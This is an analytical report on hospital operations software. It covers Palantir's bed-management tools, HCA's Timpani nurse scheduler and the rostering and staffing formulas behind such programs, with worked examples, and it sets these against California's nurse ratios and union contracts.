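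Other hospitals have reported similar gains without Palantir. Johns Hopkins opened its command centre about five years before Palantir's first hospital customers signed up, and reported assigning beds to emergency patients 38% faster. Varghese warns that such figures don't prove the technology caused the gains, because hospitals often redesign procedures, change staffing and monitor delays more closely at the same time.

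At Johns Hopkins, occupancy rose from 85% to 92%, so the same number of beds held about 8% more patients. More people get a bed and the hospital earns more, but unless it also adds nurses, each nurse has more patients and fewer quiet hours between a discharge and the next admission.

The Tampa students proposed a better test that would add the missing control group by comparing changes in the heart unit with changes in similar units after three, six and twelve months. Their published savings of $781,000 a year are only an estimate. The students assumed that the tool shortens the average stay by a quarter of a day and so frees 625 bed-days a year, or fewer than two beds at any one time.

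### What the TeleTracking partnership changes

Until 2025, a hospital that wanted Palantir's bed tools generally dealt directly with Palantir, whose engineers worked on site. Arnold told Bruce that Tampa General pays a premium for this help, though he considered it well worth the money. Varghese puts the cost of an advanced command centre at $10 million or more and counts only 68 fully operational ones among 6,093 US hospitals.

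TeleTracking, a Pittsburgh company, has specialised in patient flow and bed management for more than 35 years. In June 2025 it agreed with Palantir to combine its main product, Operations IQ, with Foundry and Palantir's AI platform. TeleTracking (2025) promised forecasts of demand, a shared view across several hospitals and more automation of routine work, and said the product would suit health systems of all sizes. TeleTracking's *Building the next generation of AI-enabled healthcare operations* says the new functions will work with the company's existing systems and keep "humans at the center of every decision". Both texts describe plans, and neither reports results from a hospital.

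The partnership helps Palantir reach hospitals that already buy from TeleTracking. It could also make Palantir's software harder to notice, because a hospital might use it inside a TeleTracking product without signing a contract with Palantir, and its nurses would see only the TeleTracking name.

In November 2025, TeleTracking launched Decision IQ, which simulates a hospital's need for beds and warns staff about coming delays. University of Louisville Health was an early adopter, and one of its chief nurses praised the "forward-looking view". *TeleTracking Launches Decision IQ* (Pennic, 2025) doesn't mention Palantir, so it is unclear whether the product came out of the companies' partnership or TeleTracking built it alone.

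### How a wrong input or a late discharge leads to a bad placement

In a hypothetical hospital with 300 beds, 296 are occupied at noon. Of the four empty beds, three are ordinary and one is in an isolation room, with ventilation that keeps airborne germs from spreading. Nine people are waiting for beds, including a man in the emergency department who may have tuberculosis and needs isolation. The hospital expects five patients to leave by 4 p.m., one of them from a second isolation room. The forecast for 4 p.m. is therefore 296 + 9 − 5 = 300 patients, so everyone should get a bed.

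The sensible choice is to put the man in the empty isolation room. But suppose another patient waiting, a woman with a broken hip, had a contagious infection last year and nobody removed the warning from her record. The software counts two patients who need isolation. If it ranks them by how long they have waited, and the woman arrived first, it recommends the isolation room for her. The man has to stay in the emergency department until the second room is free. The software applied its rules correctly, but the woman's record was out of date. A coordinator who phones the emergency department before accepting the recommendation may discover the mistake.

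A missing warning would be more dangerous. If nobody has recorded that the man may have tuberculosis, the software will treat him like any other patient and could suggest a shared room.

A late discharge can disrupt bed assignments even when every record is correct. Suppose the recovery unit is full, and four surgical patients must leave before the next operations can start. The man with suspected tuberculosis can wait a little because he is already in a closed room in the emergency department. The software forecasts that the second isolation room will be free at 2 p.m., so it suggests giving all four empty beds, including the one in isolation, to the surgical patients and saving the second isolation room for him. But the patient in that room has to wait until 8 p.m. for a ride home. The man waits six hours longer than planned, while a surgical patient with no infection occupies the other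 isolation room.

Such delays are common. At UC San Diego Health, only 25% to 35% of expected discharge dates were accurate, according to *Inside UC San Diego Health's mission control for patient flow* in Becker's Hospital Review. That hospital isn't a known Palantir customer, but any forecast that relies on expected discharge dates would have the same problem. Varghese writes that command centres in general are only as reliable as the data staff enter, and that busy staff may enter a bed's status late or incompletely.

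### The complaint about infection rooms

Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse who joined the San Francisco march in September 2026, complained of almost exactly this kind of mistake. She told Gazetteer SF that hospitals that use Palantir have "so many errors", and that the software often assigns infection rooms to patients who do not need them. "Then you get infection patients and we don't have beds for them," she said.

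The complaint is plausible, and Lloyd is right that it matters, because hospitals have few isolation rooms and need time to clean one before the next patient can use it. But there is no good evidence that Lloyd saw Palantir's software do this. Lloyd works at Adventist Health Primary Care in San Luis Obispo, California, and primary care clinics don't normally have beds for patients to stay in. Adventist Health also runs hospitals, including one in San Luis Obispo, but it has no publicly known contract with Palantir and isn't on the campaigners' list of customers, which they describe as incomplete. It is a different organisation from AdventHealth in Florida, which has a large command centre.

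Lloyd was speaking generally about hospitals that use Palantir, and may have been passing on what nurses elsewhere had experienced. The article names no hospital where the mistakes happened and includes no reply from Palantir or Adventist Health. Many of the marchers don't know whether their hospital uses Palantir. A nurse in that position can see that a patient is in the wrong room, but can't tell whether the cause was a Palantir recommendation, another company's program, an old warning in the patient's record or a coordinator who had nowhere else to put the patient.

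## How Timpani builds a monthly nurse schedule

Timpani drafts a hospital unit's monthly schedule weeks in advance, which HCA's unit managers used to do by hand, and then helps the managers fill the shifts that are still open. HCA has not published the algorithm, but its executives and data scientists have described the program's inputs and outputs in talks and articles.

### From staff profiles to a posted schedule

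Timpani starts with what HCA calls a talent profile for each nurse, which lists the roles the nurse can perform and the nurse's scheduling preferences. Ben Spears, who leads Timpani's development, described the profiles at a Palantir customer event in June 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review. With them, the program can avoid assigning a newborn intensive care shift to a nurse with no training in that care.

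Timpani also uses scheduling rules. HCA doesn't list them, but any hospital needs to limit hours and set a minimum rest between shifts. HCA says nurses asked it to prioritise the mix of experience and licences on a shift. Six new graduates make a weaker team than three new graduates and three veterans, and licensed practical nurses have shorter training than registered nurses and can't legally do everything they do.

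The program also needs a forecast of how busy the unit will be. Michael Schlosser, HCA's chief transformation officer, said in the KFF podcast interview *AI at Scale* (2026) that machine learning models make this forecast. It gives a number of patients, so HCA has to apply a staffing target to work out how many shifts to fill.

Timpani may also take cost into account. MEDITECH, which supplies HCA's electronic health records, published a summary of a webinar Schlosser gave in late 2023 about HCA's new technology. According to the summary, *HCA Healthcare’s Michael Schlosser, MD, Senior VP of Care Transformation and Innovation*, the algorithms also analyse "cost data", and the schedule balances costs against patient demand and staff requests. HCA's own articles about Timpani don't list cost as an input, and the summary doesn't explain which costs count. HCA should say whether the program only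 tries to avoid expensive overtime and agency nurses, which few people would object to, or can also save money by leaving a shift short, which would give the union a much stronger case.

The schedule generator uses these inputs to produce a draft. HCA says the generator takes thousands of inputs and "runs millions of scenarios" to find the best schedule for the unit.

A manager then reviews the draft. Before TriStar Hendersonville in Tennessee began using Timpani, nurses there worried about machine errors. Chesaney Leach, the hospital's director of medical and surgical services, assured them that she would check the schedules herself.

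Schlosser told KFF that HCA had trouble getting managers elsewhere to accept the program's schedules, and that they edited the drafts to look more like the ones they would have written. He called Timpani "a little bit of a cautionary tale", because HCA had not understood how much of a schedule depends on the personal relationship between a manager and the team. For example, a manager may know that one nurse looks after a sick parent on Thursdays, or that another agreed to work Christmas in return for Easter, even if nobody has entered this in a profile.

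Critics describe a far more rigid system. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for someone able to override the AI scheduling system, and works a shift she had asked to have off. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences with several products. Schlosser's account shows that HCA's managers can change the schedules Timpani produces, but not that a nurse with a complaint can easily get a manager to do so.

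After the manager posts the schedule, nurses can find and pick up extra open shifts in the mobile app. HCA's chief analytics officer, Mangesh Patil, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The 'immediate value' of AI at HCA* that Timpani also offers managers "intelligent staffing decision support" at this stage. Patil did not describe the support, but his remark means that Timpani helps with staffing as well as scheduling.

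### The nurse rostering problem

Researchers have studied this kind of scheduling, called nurse rostering, for decades as part of operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. The standard version of the problem illustrates what any program like Timpani has to deal with, but HCA's algorithm may work differently.

Nurse schedules are hard to build because they have to account for many requirements at once. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* lists legal rules, the number and skills of the nurses each shift needs, and the wishes of individual staff. A nurse who wrote the schedules for one small floor told the American Nurses Association that each one involved more than 7,000 variables.

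The mathematical model has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of nurse, day and shift:

x(n, d, s) = 1 if nurse n works shift s on day d, and 0 if not.

A unit with 30 nurses, a 28-day schedule and two shifts a day has 30 × 28 × 2 = 1,680 of these variables. Each nurse can work the day shift, work the night shift or be off on each of the 28 days, which allows 3⁸⁴⁰ different schedules, a number with 401 digits. Even millions of scenarios are a tiny fraction of that. Good methods can rule out huge groups of bad schedules at once, without trying each one. But "the best schedule possible" may only mean the best one the program found.

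Some rules are hard, meaning that the program may never break them. Typical ones are:

- One shift a day: x(n, d, day) + x(n, d, night) ≤ 1.
- Rest: x(n, d, night) + x(n, d + 1, day) ≤ 1, so nobody works a day shift straight after a night shift.
- Hours: the sum of x(n, d, s) over all days and shifts is at most nurse n's maximum.
- Licences and skills: x(n, d, s) = 0 if nurse n lacks a qualification that the shift requires.

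Other rules are soft. The program may break them, but each violation adds penalty points, and the program looks for the schedule with the fewest points. In a simple version with only two soft rules, the total to minimise is

G × (number of missing nurses) + R × (number of refused requests).

The program counts missing nurses by subtracting the number working each shift from the number required, then adding up the shortfalls. People choose the weights, G and R. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015), which sets out the rules of a contest for researchers, gives a penalty of 30 points for each nurse short of the optimal number and 10 for each shift assigned to a nurse who did not want it. It also penalises stretches of work that are too long or too short.

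Published models differ on whether a shift may be short of nurses. *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units* (2023) penalizes shortages but allows them, so its method can still produce a schedule with gaps. *Integrated patient-to-room and nurse-to-patient assignment in hospital wards* (2023) requires every shift to have the required number, so a ward with too few nurses gets no valid schedule. *Exploiting problem structure in a genetic algorithm approach* (2008) describes a third approach, from a large British hospital, in which a program first checks whether a ward has enough nurses for the week. If it doesn't, the program adds temporary "bank" nurses before building the schedule.

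HCA hasn't said which approach Timpani takes. Its app offers nurses open shifts, so the generator can probably leave some shifts unfilled, although some open shifts arise later when people call in sick.

### A weekend with too few nurses

A very small ward shows what the weights do. It has three nurses, Ana, Ben and Carla, and needs one of them on each day shift and each night shift from Friday to Sunday, six shifts in all. All three are qualified for every shift. The hard rules are that each nurse works at most one shift a day, no day shift after a night shift, and at most two shifts over the three days.

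Three nurses working two shifts each can just cover all six. But Ana has asked for both Saturday and Sunday off. If the manager grants both requests, Ana can work only on Friday, and the ward has 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 shifts of work available. One shift stays empty. The only other way out is to refuse one of Ana's requests, as in this roster:

| Nurse | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Day | Off | Night (had asked for the day off) |
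| Ben | Night | Night | Off |
| Carla | Off | Day | Day |

With the competition's weights, this roster scores 10 points for the refused request. Giving Ana the whole weekend off and leaving Sunday night empty scores 30. The program therefore makes Ana work. Now suppose that the hospital has lost several nurses over refused holidays and raises the weight for a refused request to 40. Nothing else about the ward changes, but the program now lets Ana stay home:

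| Roster | Empty shifts | Refused requests | Points if a gap costs 30 and a refusal 10 | Points if a gap costs 30 and a refusal 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana works Sunday night | 0 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Ana has the weekend off | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The program could rearrange the other shifts to leave any one of the six empty, not just Sunday night, for the same 30 points. A manager may know that a colleague from the next ward would happily take Friday's day shift, but that nobody volunteers for Sunday night. The program can't use that knowledge unless someone gives the two gaps different weights.

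If Ben is on leave, at least two of the six shifts stay empty whatever the weights are, because Ana and Carla can work at most four between them. The weights still determine whether the program refuses one of Ana's requests or leaves a third shift empty. To fill all six, the hospital has to find another nurse.

The other way to remove a gap is to lower the number of nurses required. If the hospital decides that Sunday night needs nobody, because the neighbouring ward can watch the patients, Ana gets the weekend off and the roster gets a perfect score of zero. A perfect score, like a met staffing target, doesn't mean the ward has enough nurses.

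HCA has not published Timpani's weights or said who sets them. They could be the same across the company, or each manager might be able to adjust them. Knowing who sets them would help determine how much of a unit's schedule HCA's head office in Nashville controls.

### The 98% figure

HCA's best-known result for Timpani is that nurses got the days off they asked for 98% of the time. MEDITECH reported this figure in late 2023, when only nine hospitals had the tool. HCA gave the same figure in April 2025 without saying when it was measured or at how many hospitals. HCA was probably repeating the early result, though the rate could have stayed at 98% as the program spread to dozens of new hospitals.

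HCA has also not said how often managers granted such requests before Timpani. If they already granted 95%, the improvement is small. The number of requests each nurse could make is unclear too, and a hospital that allows two a month can reach 98% much more easily than one that allows ten. The figure covers only requests not to work on a given day, so a nurse who always gets those days off might still have a bad mix of day and night shifts.

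Even if the 98% figure is true and typical, it doesn't show whether the unit had enough nurses. In the example, the roster that gives Ana the whole weekend off grants every request but leaves a shift empty. So HCA's claim that its nurses get their days off and the union's claim that shifts are short could both be true. To show that it had granted requests without leaving shifts short, HCA would need to publish the share of shifts left unfilled alongside the share of requests granted.

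### How much time Timpani saves

HCA's figures for the time Timpani saves have become more modest. At the Palantir event in 2023, Spears said the software had cut the work of making a schedule from between 10 and 20 hours a month to one. The following year, HealthTrust put the average at 15 hours before Timpani and three hours after. Since 15 is the middle of Spears's range, the two estimates differ mainly in how long scheduling takes with the software.

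In a June 2026 management journal article, *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, HCA's transformation chief, Schlosser, reported that an AI tool had reduced scheduling to two to three hours per cycle "at one site". The abstract doesn't name the tool, but it is almost certainly Timpani. According to the abstract, more than 1,000 nursing departments use the tool, and HCA had introduced Timpani at about 130 hospitals by then, or roughly eight departments per hospital.

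The early figure was probably too optimistic because it came from the first few hospitals, where HCA's engineers were nearby and managers had agreed to try something new. Speaking about hospital technology in general, Schlosser told KFF that many products can be made to "work in a pilot" but then fail at scale once the excitement has gone. The remark fits Timpani well, and Schlosser acknowledged that managers' later edits used up some of the time the program was supposed to save. HCA hasn't said whether the three hours include that editing.

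HCA's magazine also reports that Timpani has saved nursing leaders "hundreds of hours" since 2023, which may mean hundreds of hours each. The 2024 figures suggest that each monthly schedule takes 12 hours less, which would save one manager 288 hours over two years. Hundreds of hours would be a surprisingly low total for the whole company, because at that rate 50 managers would save 600 hours in a single month.

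These numbers come from HCA or people who work there, and none of the published accounts explains how the company measured the time. Building a schedule by hand is tedious, though, so I would still be surprised if Timpani saved no time.

### Who designed it

HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* says the company's innovation department built Timpani "in-house" in collaboration with Palantir, and identifies the developers as HCA data scientists managed by Hannah Marshall. It doesn't say which parts Palantir's engineers wrote. By this account, HCA's staff had a large part in the tool's rules, and HCA could presumably change them, although the protesting union treats Timpani mainly as Palantir's.

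HCA says nurses took part from the start. The team began at UCF Lake Nona Hospital in Orlando, where it asked staff about their problems with scheduling. "We didn't start with a bunch of people in Nashville," Spears told HCA's magazine. Ray Matsumoto, a data scientist on the team, also visited Henrico Doctors' Hospital to hear how long it took to produce a schedule. Staff feedback later led to the mobile version, which HCA calls the most requested feature.

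But most of the people HCA mentions in these accounts are managers. Matsumoto met nursing leaders, and both Patil and HealthTrust credit nursing leaders with shaping the design. The magazine quotes three hospital employees, one of whom is a director and another of whom draws up schedules for a newborn intensive care unit. Only Lenora King, a licensed practical nurse at Lake Nona, appears simply as a user of the tool, and she praises its convenience. Managers want to finish a schedule quickly and cover every shift, while nurses care more about which shifts they get and how many colleagues will be there.

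HCA consulted managers on the design for years but, according to Schlosser, still missed much of what they consider when they write a schedule.

### Which parts are AI

HCA has described Timpani in ways that seem to conflict. The article about HCA's data scientists calls it a "rules-based logic algorithm". HealthTrust writes that Timpani uses machine learning to predict patient volume and staffing needs. In HCA Healthcare's *In Our Hospitals*, Schlosser calls it the company's first truly "artificial intelligence-driven solution".

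The first two descriptions fit different parts of the product. The forecasts come from machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict how busy a unit will be. If HCA's description is accurate, the generator follows rules that people wrote. The app that displays the schedule and offers open shifts doesn't need AI.

Whether the generator counts as AI depends on the definition. Wells and Park, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, use the term for systems that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. They exclude older hospital tools that add up points by fixed criteria. By that definition, the forecasts are AI but a purely rules-based generator is not, although Wells and Park list Timpani as a whole under AI scheduling.

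Other researchers use "AI" more broadly. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity* (Gilad, Farbstein-Aljanati and colleagues, 2026) examines doctors' night shifts at an Israeli children's hospital. The "AI-based" program in the study searches for the schedule that best satisfies hard and soft rules, which the chief residents enter. The paper uses "rule-based" only for the hospital's previous program, which filled one shift at a time in a fixed order of priority. Timpani's millions of scenarios sound more like the newer program, although HCA calls Timpani "rule-based."

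At the Israeli hospital, the program also spread night shifts more evenly among doctors, but it did not reduce the total. The share of monthly schedules with more than six night shifts for one doctor fell from 16.6% to 3.9%. The hospital had almost the same number of night shifts to cover in both years, 3,246 and then 3,273, and the average doctor's load did not fall.

For a nurse with a bad schedule, whether the forecast or the generator caused the problem matters more than what the software is called. If the unit is short because the model predicted 20 patients and 26 came, HCA needs a better forecast or more spare staff. If the program keeps rejecting the same nurse's requests, someone should check the rules and weights. Schlosser has said that "AI gets better the more people use it". That can be true of a forecast when HCA retrains the model on new data, but a rules-based generator improves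 only when somebody changes its rules.

In late 2023, according to MEDITECH, HCA was working on adding a third kind of software, generative AI (the technology behind chatbots), to help adjust schedules at short notice and notify nurses by text message. It is unclear whether HCA ever introduced it.

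## How the number of nurses on a shift and their patients are decided

A scheduling program needs the number of nurses a shift requires before it can fill the shift. That number normally comes from multiplying the census, or count of patients, by a staffing target that managers choose. The schedule generator chooses which nurses work. In the fictional story that opens Wells and Park's report, an AI scheduling system decides "how many and which nurses" work.

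### The staffing formula

Nursing hours per patient day can also be turned into the number of shifts to fill each day:

nurse shifts per day = census × target nursing hours per patient day ÷ length of a shift in hours.

According to Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?*, HCA's nurses change shifts every 12 hours. The unit with 24 patients and a target of six nursing hours per patient per day therefore has 24 × 6 ÷ 12 = 12 shifts to fill each day, with six nurses working at a time.

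If management lowers the target to 4.8 hours, the same unit needs 9.6 shifts a day, and the average nurse has five patients (24 ÷ 4.8) instead of four. The only difference between the two cases is one number in the software's settings.

A hospital can't schedule 0.6 of a nurse, so someone also has to decide how to round. Rounding up to ten shifts would give the unit five nurses day and night, with 4.8 patients each. Rounding down to nine would leave four nurses on one of the two shifts, with six patients each. On a small unit, rounding can affect a nurse's workload more than a modest change in the target would.

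Two hospitals with the same target can also have very different workloads, depending on whose hours they count. If the 6.0 hours include a charge nurse who takes no patients, the other five nurses share all 24 patients. If they include nursing assistants, the registered nurses may each have even more patients.

In most hospitals, senior nursing and finance managers agree on the targets as part of the annual budget. HCA hasn't said who sets them for its units, or whether a local manager can change the number Timpani uses. Schlosser, HCA's transformation chief, told KFF that the program takes "whoever the team is you have on this unit" and deploys them, so it starts from the nurses HCA has already hired. The union says an office in Nashville now decides staffing. If that office also sets the targets, it has far more power over workloads than it would from editing schedules alone.

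Some of HCA's software may influence the number of nurses more directly. In HCA Healthcare's article about its data scientists, Grant Swigart describes models of COVID, flu and other infections that estimate "potential patient work intensity to inform staffing needs." Alexa Zylstra, who worked on Timpani for maternity units, says it helps ensure the right level of care for each phase of labour. A woman in early labour needs much less nursing care than a woman about to give birth. Neither says whether the software can change a unit's staffing requirement without a manager's approval.

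### Four ways a unit can end up short

Suppose the unit has 24 patients and five nurses tonight. At 6.0 nursing hours per patient per day, it should have six nurses. The table lists four possible explanations for the shortfall.

| Cause | Patients forecast | Target hours per patient day | Nurses required | Nurses scheduled | Nurses working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low target | 24 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
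| Low forecast | 20 | 6.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfilled shift | 24 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Nurse sent home or to another unit | 24 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Nurses average 4.8 patients each in every row, but in the first two rows the hospital's records would show a fully staffed schedule.

Management decides to set a low target, and the software applies it. Software could still contribute to low targets if it suggested them based on past staffing, because a unit that was short of nurses last year would then appear to need fewer. HCA hasn't said that Timpani does this. Palantir promotes its hospital software as a way to save money. *Unify your hospital to enable data-driven decisions with AI-optimized software*, a joint presentation by Palantir and Amazon's cloud business (Gonzalez, McCourt and Bakkaloglu), promises that hospitals can see more patients at lower cost, with the same or better quality. But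 a hospital can also cut its nursing costs by using fewer agency nurses, so the promise isn't evidence that customers lower their targets.

The software is most clearly at fault when the forecast is too low. But even a good forecast that is right on average will be too low on roughly half of all shifts, so a manager who schedules for exactly the predicted number of patients will often be short of nurses. Management decides how many spare nurses to pay for, and whether to call one in when the 21st patient arrives. To have one spare nurse on every shift, this unit would have to pay for 730 extra shifts a year, which explains why hospitals are reluctant to do it.

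A shift can stay unfilled because the generator couldn't find enough nurses, or because someone called in sick. Timpani then offers the shift to other nurses in its app. Spears, who leads Timpani's development, has talked about using its records to recognise nurses who pick up extra shifts or help out in other units, according to HCA Healthcare. If nobody volunteers, management has to pay for overtime or an agency nurse, or close beds. Managers can also create gaps by editing Timpani's drafts. Schlosser said that when they did this, HCA lost some of the benefit of spreading staff more evenly.

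Over the longer term, the hospital can hire more nurses. HCA cites an "industry-wide staff shortage" as one reason it developed Timpani. Wells and Park call the shortage a myth and point out that healthcare leads US job growth. But job growth doesn't rule out a shortage, because demand for nurses may be growing faster, and a region with plenty of nurses may still have few who want to work Sunday nights at a particular hospital. If nurses are available but won't accept the pay or the workload, management can do more about unfilled shifts by changing those conditions than scheduling software can.

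Moving a nurse to another ward can seem reasonable at the time but leave the first ward short later in the shift. Suppose six nurses arrive at 7 p.m. for 20 patients. The target for 20 patients is five nurses, so the staffing office sends the sixth to a busier ward. By midnight, four more patients have come up from the emergency department. The software may have recommended the move or left those four patients out of its forecast. But managers decide how quickly to release a spare nurse and whether the ward can get one back. If nurses who go home early aren't paid for the lost hours, managers also have a financial reason to release them quickly.

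These causes can combine. A unit with a tight staffing target is less able to cope with a bad forecast, and if one nurse is then out sick, the shift becomes much harder for everyone else.

### Tools for the day of the shift

Gonzalez and colleagues list nurse scheduling, schedule balancing and nurse staffing as separate functions of Palantir's platform, so a hospital may have one without the others.

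Cleveland Clinic's Staffing Matrix is the best-described example. For each unit, it shows how many registered nurses and support staff are scheduled, who has been added, who has called off and who is floating in from elsewhere. Managers can look at the coming shift, week or month. A central staffing team that works around the clock sees the same information, and managers can tell the team early that they will need help.

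Before the clinic had the tool, staffing a shift took repeated phone calls and improvised meetings at all hours. Nelita Iuppa, a nursing executive there, told Cleveland Clinic's publication for nurses that knowing days ahead who is available means fewer last-minute changes. This also helps nurses, since a last-minute change often means a call on their day off. But the phone calls could also let a charge nurse explain that a unit with enough nurses on paper had two patients getting rapidly worse. A staffing office that relies only on the tool may miss this.

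It is less clear how much the tool does beyond showing information. The clinic's article describes current numbers and projections, while HealthITAnalytics' *Cleveland Clinic to Improve Hospital Operations Through AI Command Center* reports that the wider Virtual Command Center gives real-time recommendations, including on staffing levels. The clinic hasn't published how often managers follow these recommendations, or whether nurses have had more or fewer patients since the tool was introduced.

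Much less is known about HCA's tool for the day of a shift. Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee list a "Day-of Assignment Workflow" among the software that manages nurses' time at HCA, citing a September 2023 Palantir video about staffing at the chain. "Assignment" could mean giving patients to nurses or sending nurses to units. If it means the first, it supports Monica Gonzalez's remark in Austin about "patient assignments."

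HCA's 2025 article about Timpani covers schedules, extra shifts and requests for days off, but describes no function for matching nurses to patients. Its opening includes the phrase "the right nurse is with the right patient at the right time," which sounds like patient assignment but may just be a slogan.

HCA has been interested in such a tool. A.Team's *Optimizing nurse assignments through innovative prototyping* describes a prototype that a small team of contractors built for the chain. It was meant to share out work more fairly by balancing "workload intensity, capacity, and unit capability". The page is undated, but it lists the number of HCA hospitals as 186, which was the total in mid-2023. It doesn't mention Palantir or Timpani. A.Team credits the prototype with better care and greater efficiency, but gives no figures and no sign that nurses used it on a ward. The prototype's ideas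 may have been used in the workflow in Palantir's video, but nothing published connects the two.

### How an assignment tool could balance the work

A simple assignment tool would score each patient's acuity and divide the patients among the nurses so that the nurses' total scores are as equal as possible. It would also have to follow fixed rules, such as never assigning a patient on a dialysis machine to a nurse who can't run one.

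For example, two nurses, Dana and Eli, share six patients. The patients score 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 4 (very demanding). The tool gives Dana the patients who scored 4, 1 and 1, and Eli those who scored 3, 2 and 1. Each nurse has three patients and six points, so the division looks fair.

Suppose one of Dana's easy patients has become very ill since the last scoring and should be a 4. Dana's real total is now nine points and Eli's is still six, but the screen still shows a tie. With the correct score, the tool could have given one nurse patients scored 4, 3 and 1 and the other patients scored 4, 2 and 1, for totals of eight and seven.

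Mistakes in training records cause a different problem. Suppose the patient with a score of 3 is on dialysis, and only Eli knows how to run the machine. If the records wrongly list Dana as trained, the tool could swap the two nurses' patients, since the total scores are equal. Eli would then have to run the machine for Dana's patient as well as care for three others. If the records omit Eli's training, the tool will find nobody for the dialysis patient, even though Eli is qualified and on the ward.

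Even correct scores leave out some of a nurse's work. A nurse with three patients spread along a corridor has a harder shift than one with three in neighbouring rooms. A new graduate may need help from the nurse next door, whose total doesn't include the time spent helping. Charge nurses routinely allow for this, so they need to be able to change what the tool suggests.

Nurses have complained about acuity scores from other hospital software. In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, an essay for Coda Story, an intensive care nurse describes a system that scored patients "on a scale of one to infinity", which nobody understood. Nurses had used the older ratings of low, medium or high need to argue that a patient needed a nurse of their own. The new scores may have measured acuity well, but nurses couldn't use them this way and lost their best argument for more staff.

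National Nurses United, a union campaigning against such systems, claims in its magazine that AI in electronic health records often misjudges acuity and so leaves units dangerously short of nurses, according to Tone Madison, a Wisconsin news site. The claim is about health records software, not Palantir's. In a 2024 survey covered by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. HCA hasn't said whether its charge nurses could change the scores in an assignment tool.

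### California's fixed ratios

California law limits all of these decisions by setting a maximum number of patients per nurse for each type of hospital unit. *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios*, a page from the California health workers' union UNAC/UHCP, lists the legal limits beside stricter ones that apparently come from the union's contract with the hospital group Kaiser Permanente. Dividing 24 by the number of patients per nurse converts each legal limit into nursing hours per patient day.

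| Type of unit | Most patients per nurse by law | Equivalent hours per patient day | Most patients per nurse at Kaiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and surgical | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Telemetry (heart monitoring) | 4 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Emergency, ordinary visits | 4 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Children's | 4 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Step-down (between intensive and ordinary care) | 3 | 8.0 | 3 |
| Recovery after surgery | 2 | 12.0 | 2 |

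The lower target in the worked example, 4.8 hours, equals the legal minimum for a medical and surgical unit in California. The unit with 24 patients and five nurses would therefore be legal there, although it is one nurse short of its own target. With five nurses, it would break the law only when the 26th patient arrived.

The limits apply to the patients actually present. The rule for step-down units, quoted in California Department of Public Health's *AFL 07 26*, requires the ratio "at all times", so a hospital can't excuse a violation by blaming a low forecast. California Hospital Association (2025) lists penalties of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. These amounts are small for a large chain, but repeated violations could cost more than adding the nurse needed to meet the ratio.

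California also requires hospitals to have a patient classification system, which estimates how much care each patient needs, and to add staff beyond the ratio if the estimates show they are needed. The California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022) explains that inspectors check both the ratio and this system. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Patient Classification System*, the hospital must validate its estimates for every unit and shift, and have a way to test how accurate that validation is. If a Californian hospital used Palantir's software to score patients' care needs for staffing, inspectors would have good reason under these rules to ask for evidence that the scores were right.

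California law is less strict about nurses' experience. The ratio rule, *R-37-01* (2003), counts licensed vocational nurses, who have shorter training, as well as registered nurses, and a shift made up largely of new graduates can meet the ratio. But the rule forbids hospitals to assign nurses to a unit until they have had an orientation and shown that they are competent there, so a staffing office can't fill a shortage with just any nurse who is free.

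### Where HCA's other hospitals are

California is the only state with HCA hospitals that has a general law fixing the number of patients per nurse, and only a few of HCA's hospitals are there. Florida and Texas, which have by far the most HCA hospitals, have no such law. Oregon has also passed fixed ratios, but HCA has no hospitals there.

Federal staffing rules apply nationwide but are vague. To be paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must have "adequate numbers" of nurses and other staff to care for all its patients as needed, but the rule sets no ratio or number of hours. An inspector can still find that a hospital had too few nurses, but a nurse on a busy night can't point to a specific limit that the hospital has broken.

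Texas, Nevada and Colorado require hospitals by law to form staffing committees that include nurses. In Texas, nurses who provide direct care must make up at least 60% of the committee. The committee recommends a staffing plan and, at least twice a year, compares it with the staffing that units actually had. It can't impose a ratio, and the hospital's governing body makes the final decision. Still, a committee at a Texas hospital that uses Timpani is well placed to ask for the target, the forecast and the number of unfilled shifts. If the plan sets a low target, however, comparing it with actual staffing won't show that the target is too low.

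Ohio, where Cleveland Clinic has most of its hospitals, also requires a nursing committee and a written staffing plan. Florida, home to Tampa General and dozens of HCA hospitals, requires neither fixed ratios nor staffing committees.

### What union contracts can add

A union contract can set staffing numbers where the law does not, and it can restrict how managers use software. It covers only hospitals where nurses have a union, however. National Nurses United represents nurses at 19 HCA hospitals in seven states, and its contracts don't cover the rest of the chain.

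A contract clause can apply to a scheduling program without mentioning AI. About 500 unionised nurses at an HCA psychiatric centre in Missouri have filed a grievance claiming that the company isn't doing enough to honour their scheduling preferences, according to Bot Mutiny. An arbitrator can rule on the grievance without deciding whether Timpani, the scheduling program, is AI or who wrote its code.

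Nurses in New York have gone further and won clauses on AI itself. On January 12, 2026, members of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an affiliate of National Nurses United, went on strike at three large hospital systems: Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian. About 10,500 nurses at the first two ratified three-year contracts on February 11, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses rejected a similar proposal and stayed on strike. More than 4,000 of them approved their own contract on February 21, after 41 days.

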